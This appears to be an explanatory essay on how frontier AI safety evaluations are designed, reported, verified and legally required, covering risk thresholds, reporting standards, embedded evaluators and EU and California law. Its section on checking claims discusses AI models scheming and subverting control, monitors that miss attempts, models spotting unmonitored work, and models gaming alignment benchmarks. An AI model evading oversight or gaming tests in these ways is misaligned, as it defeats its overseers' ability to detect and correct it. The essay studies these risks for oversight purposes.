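Most companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, but a developer or regulator could set a limit on the risk itself. US nuclear regulators, for example, require the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the likelihood of such an event. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which also limits how much each component of an AI system may add to the expected harm.

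A capability threshold is easier to test, since an evaluator can watch a model succeed or fail, but it doesn't show how strong the safeguards need to be. Halstead and Righetti's estimate can help. If the ability would cause $1–10 billion of extra expected damage a year without safeguards, and a regulator would accept $100 million, the safeguards have to reduce the damage by a factor of 10 to 100.

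Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for weights anyone can download. The paper also compares existing policies and finds that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. A model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even if both companies tested it perfectly.

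Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative and decline to set a number for biological weapons because there is too little evidence. For now, a capability threshold with a written explanation of the harm behind it is probably the best a developer can do in biology. In cybersecurity, where some data on damage exists, it makes sense to state the acceptable risk first and derive the capability threshold from it.

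### Margins and rules fixed in advance

Because real use may be riskier than the test, Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering. They would treat a benchmark failure rate as the minimum for real use and multiply it to allow for what the test missed. Suppose a developer will accept ten failures in 10,000 relevant requests, or 0.1%, but thinks that real requests might cause failures three times as often as test requests and that the number of requests might double before the next test. To allow for both, it should require a failure rate below a sixth of 0.1%. Showing this takes 18,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000.

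A wider margin causes more false alarms. A model with a true failure rate of 0.005% is well within this limit, but a rule that allows no failures in 18,000 trials would block it 59% of the time. The developer could instead allow up to three failures in about 46,500 trials. This gives the same protection against a bad model and lets the good one through 79% of the time.

Evaluators can also leave a margin by testing for an ability weaker than the dangerous one, but this may give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better elicitation method could reveal both abilities at the same time.

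Before the test begins, the developer should write down how many trials it will run, how many failures it will allow and what it will do in response to each possible result. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer repeats the test up to five times and reports the first clean run, the chance of getting one rises to more than 20%.

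Developers can also use a rule to decide when to run a more realistic test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests using results from earlier trials with people to predict, from a new model's benchmark scores, how much it would help users do harm. The developer would run a new trial only when the prediction crosses a preset limit or as a spot check. This saves months of work on minor updates, provided the spot checks are frequent enough to show when the predictions are no longer accurate.

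Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model completes more than 5% of attacks on a simulated company network, the developer may release it only if a red team with a $10,000 budget fails to find a universal jailbreak. If the protection falls short, the developer should pause until it improves. Most of the twelve company policies they reviewed are less definite. They use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. A developer may have a good reason to override its own rule, such as discovering that a scoring program is faulty, so it should name in advance who can do so and require that person to record the reason.

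## Reporting the evaluation and having it checked

A rule written in advance constrains a developer only if other people can see whether the developer followed it. The evaluation therefore needs a written record that lets someone who wasn't involved find its weak points. A complete record has ten items, each with a note in italics on how much of it a standard benchmark run supplies.

1. The decision that the evaluation informs, and who will make it. *Blank.*
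2. The threat model and risk scenarios, with reasons for leaving others out. *Blank.*
3. The critical capability, and the threshold at which the decision changes. *Blank.*
4. The tests, and what a pass or a failure on each would leave open. *Tests supplied, limits usually blank.*
5. The elicitation: model version, tools, attempts, computing budget and training, compared with what the attacker could manage. *Settings supplied, comparison blank.*
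6. The attacks on safeguards: who attacked, for how long, at what cost and with what success. *Blank, unless the items include attacks.*
7. The conditions of use: instructions, permissions, users and monitoring. *Blank.*
8. The uncertainty: the range of failure rates the results allow, and why real use may differ. *Range supplied or easy to calculate, the rest blank.*
9. The decision rule: which result leads to which action, and who can override it. *Blank.*
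10. The events that require a retest, such as a new version, new permissions, a new jailbreak or an incident. *Blank.*

The benchmark's makers leave these blanks because they can't know what each reader has to decide. A retailer choosing a chat assistant could fill in most of them with a sentence each, but a developer whose model might help with nerve agents would spend most of the evaluation effort on them.

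The parts a benchmark does supply are unusually easy to check. Anyone with the items, the scoring program and access to the model can repeat the run, while outsiders can't easily repeat AISI's attack on its own simulated network. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that US policy should require powerful systems to be checked consistently against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Jake Taylor runs an AI company and earlier set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

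### What published guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance on reporting is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, though much of it would also apply to other subjects.

| Item in the record | What STREAM asks for | What it leaves out |
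|---|---|---|
| Decision | How long the developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment | Who decided, and between which options |
| Threat model | The threat model the test is relevant to | Threats that nobody tested |
| Capability and threshold | Results that would rule a worrying capability in or out | Why the threshold is at that level |
| Tests | Number and type of items, a sample item and answer, grading methods, a human or other baseline | Full requirements for tests other than benchmarks |
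| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods | Whether a real attacker could do the same |
| Safeguard attacks | Nothing beyond which safeguards were active | Whether anyone tried to get past them |
| Conditions of use | Nothing specific | How the product differs from the tested model |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, margins of error, results under other conditions | How real use may differ |
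| Decision rule | What would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand | What the developer would then do |
| Retest | Predictions of performance in the near future | Events that trigger a new test |

Under STREAM, developers should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, which most companies would probably rather leave out. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM is a standard for the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A careful report of a bad test could meet every requirement.

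Good reporting can still help readers spot a bad test. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how some of the company's models got a bias score of 0 on BBQ, the best possible result. Staff were optimistic until a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. A reader could not have known this from the score alone, but a few sample answers, which STREAM requires, would probably have revealed it.

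Reports also need to state how a developer has changed a familiar test. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers who don't know about them will compare scores that aren't comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three had gaps, particularly in their examples of test material and their descriptions of elicitation.

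In its November 2026 recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. The evaluator asks whether the model did the right thing with a given input, whether its response made harm more likely and how severe that harm would be. Assessing severity is a useful addition to the usual pass or fail result.

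The definition excludes critical capabilities and their thresholds, which Anthropic covers in its risk reports. By contrast, a developer can meet STREAM's criteria without testing how the finished product responds when someone asks for help.

Separate criteria from Anthropic go further than STREAM on grading. STREAM asks developers to state whether they compared an automated grader with people or with other graders. Anthropic tells evaluators to calibrate graders against experts' labels, publish the level of agreement and read a sample of the transcripts themselves. It also asks them to explain how simulated users may differ from real ones, which helps with the seventh item in the record.

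*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests that readers of these reports ask what the evaluators measured and what claims that supports. For example, if a model is good at finding errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, that isn't direct evidence that it can help a user work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI recommends that evaluators answer part of the second question by stating which claim they designed the test to examine.

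### Checking a claim

Outsiders can check an evaluation more easily if the developer commits to specific claims. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), proposes this for scheming evaluations in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer states a safety claim, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it, and the public gets a report of the result. Apollo describes the principles as a minimal starting point that draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

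Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling it or its successors. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | What could refute it | What the evaluator would need |
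|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded it | Training tasks, rewards and transcripts |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest no propensity for subversion | A realistic scenario in which the model repeatedly attempts it | The model, and time to build new scenarios |
| The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company | One confirmed attempt | Records of all internal use |
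| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Planted examples that the monitors miss | The monitors and the model's unedited reasoning |

The third claim is easy to refute but hard to verify. Suppose the company's monitors cover 90% of internal use and catch 80% of the attempts they see. A single attempt has a 28% chance of escaping notice. Three independent attempts would all escape only about 2% of the time, so a clean record is good evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a single attempt. The evidence is weaker still if the model can distinguish the unmonitored 10% of its work.

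An evaluator can test those detection rates by attacking the monitors. A METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verification. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game such tests.

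Anthropic's August risk report partly answers the objection about structure. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations, so a critic can attack a particular step. For example, the report supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four subclaims, each giving reasons to think the problem is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but not if one undetected flaw in Anthropic's methods would undermine them all.

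Cotra's objection still applies to vague claims, such as "expected harm is low". A claim that monitors catch at least 80% of planted attempts is much narrower, but an evaluator can disprove it if it is false.

### A review that disputed the evidence

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

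Part of the argument relied on a survey about how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

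METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence makes the conclusion about Opus 4.6 more credible, but the developer will have to decide on the next release before similar evidence exists.

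METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covers the revisions it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what the review changed. It recommended reading the original. METR also drew on private material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to indicate where such material influenced its conclusions.

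### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who receives a finished model shortly before its release can't check most of Apollo Research's four claims. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert.

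In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower trial that OpenAI has agreed to, in which six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company examining training, evaluations and internal use, with defined limits on their access.

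AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make these arrangements credible. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. Companies should embed several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board, so that the managers responsible for a release can't filter what it hears.

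### Secrecy, dependence and time

Some details of an evaluation are too dangerous to publish. For example, a sample question from a biological evaluation, printed with the model's correct answer, could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

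METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted information, but they know the evaluator thinks the published reasons are enough.

An evaluator may also want to keep its questions secret from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for private benchmarks. In principle, this lets an evaluator test a private model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. This method doesn't show whether the questions are good, so someone independent still has to review them.

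Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate for access and often for money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges a fair market rate, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentive to please a client, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore also asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after METR publicly disputed its argument, which is mildly encouraging but only one case.

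Evaluators' technical dependence on the developer is harder to avoid. When the Alignment Research Center tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities in an early audit, Anthropic had to provide full-time scientific and engineering help. The auditors kept some of their methods private to protect the test, and Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped them find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about those methods. As a compromise, evaluators can run their first tests without revealing their methods, then ask the developer's engineers to help improve the elicitation.

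Evaluators often have little time for either stage. Some get no access before release, some get less than a week and others get more than 20 working days. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough to find and retest a weak safeguard but far too little for an eight-week laboratory trial. Longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Evaluators inside a company can reduce the delay by starting on earlier versions of a model and having their tests ready when the final version arrives.

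Evaluators may have generous access to a company and still publish nothing that outsiders can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem with the companies' September commitments, and Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator could spend four months inside a company and publish only that it found no serious problems. Readers wouldn't know whether it had examined the training data or only interviewed the people who had.

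The AI Evaluator Forum says companies should let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, with a time limit on redactions and a short list of acceptable reasons for them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Such explanations would let readers tell whether evaluators looked for a problem and found nothing or never looked, though readers may still not see the underlying evidence. A verdict on each claim, with a description of what the evaluators examined, would be more useful than a general assurance.

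### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the main legal duties to test the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must document that testing, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

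These duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

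The requirement for standardised methods favours benchmarks, while the duty to assess risks requires something closer to a threat model. The voluntary Code of Practice makes this explicit by calling for risk scenarios. Companies that sign the Code also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. They need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so other outsiders may never see the full report.

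The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, so companies propose their own limits and justify them to the AI Office. This falls short of the mandatory halts that Barnett and Thiergart propose.

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

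The federal government also has an unpublished framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The organisation Protect Democracy sued to find out what the policy was and received 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus reports that they revealed very little of the policy. Until the government publishes the framework, outsiders can't judge whether its tests are suitable or whether a model that passed them met a demanding standard.
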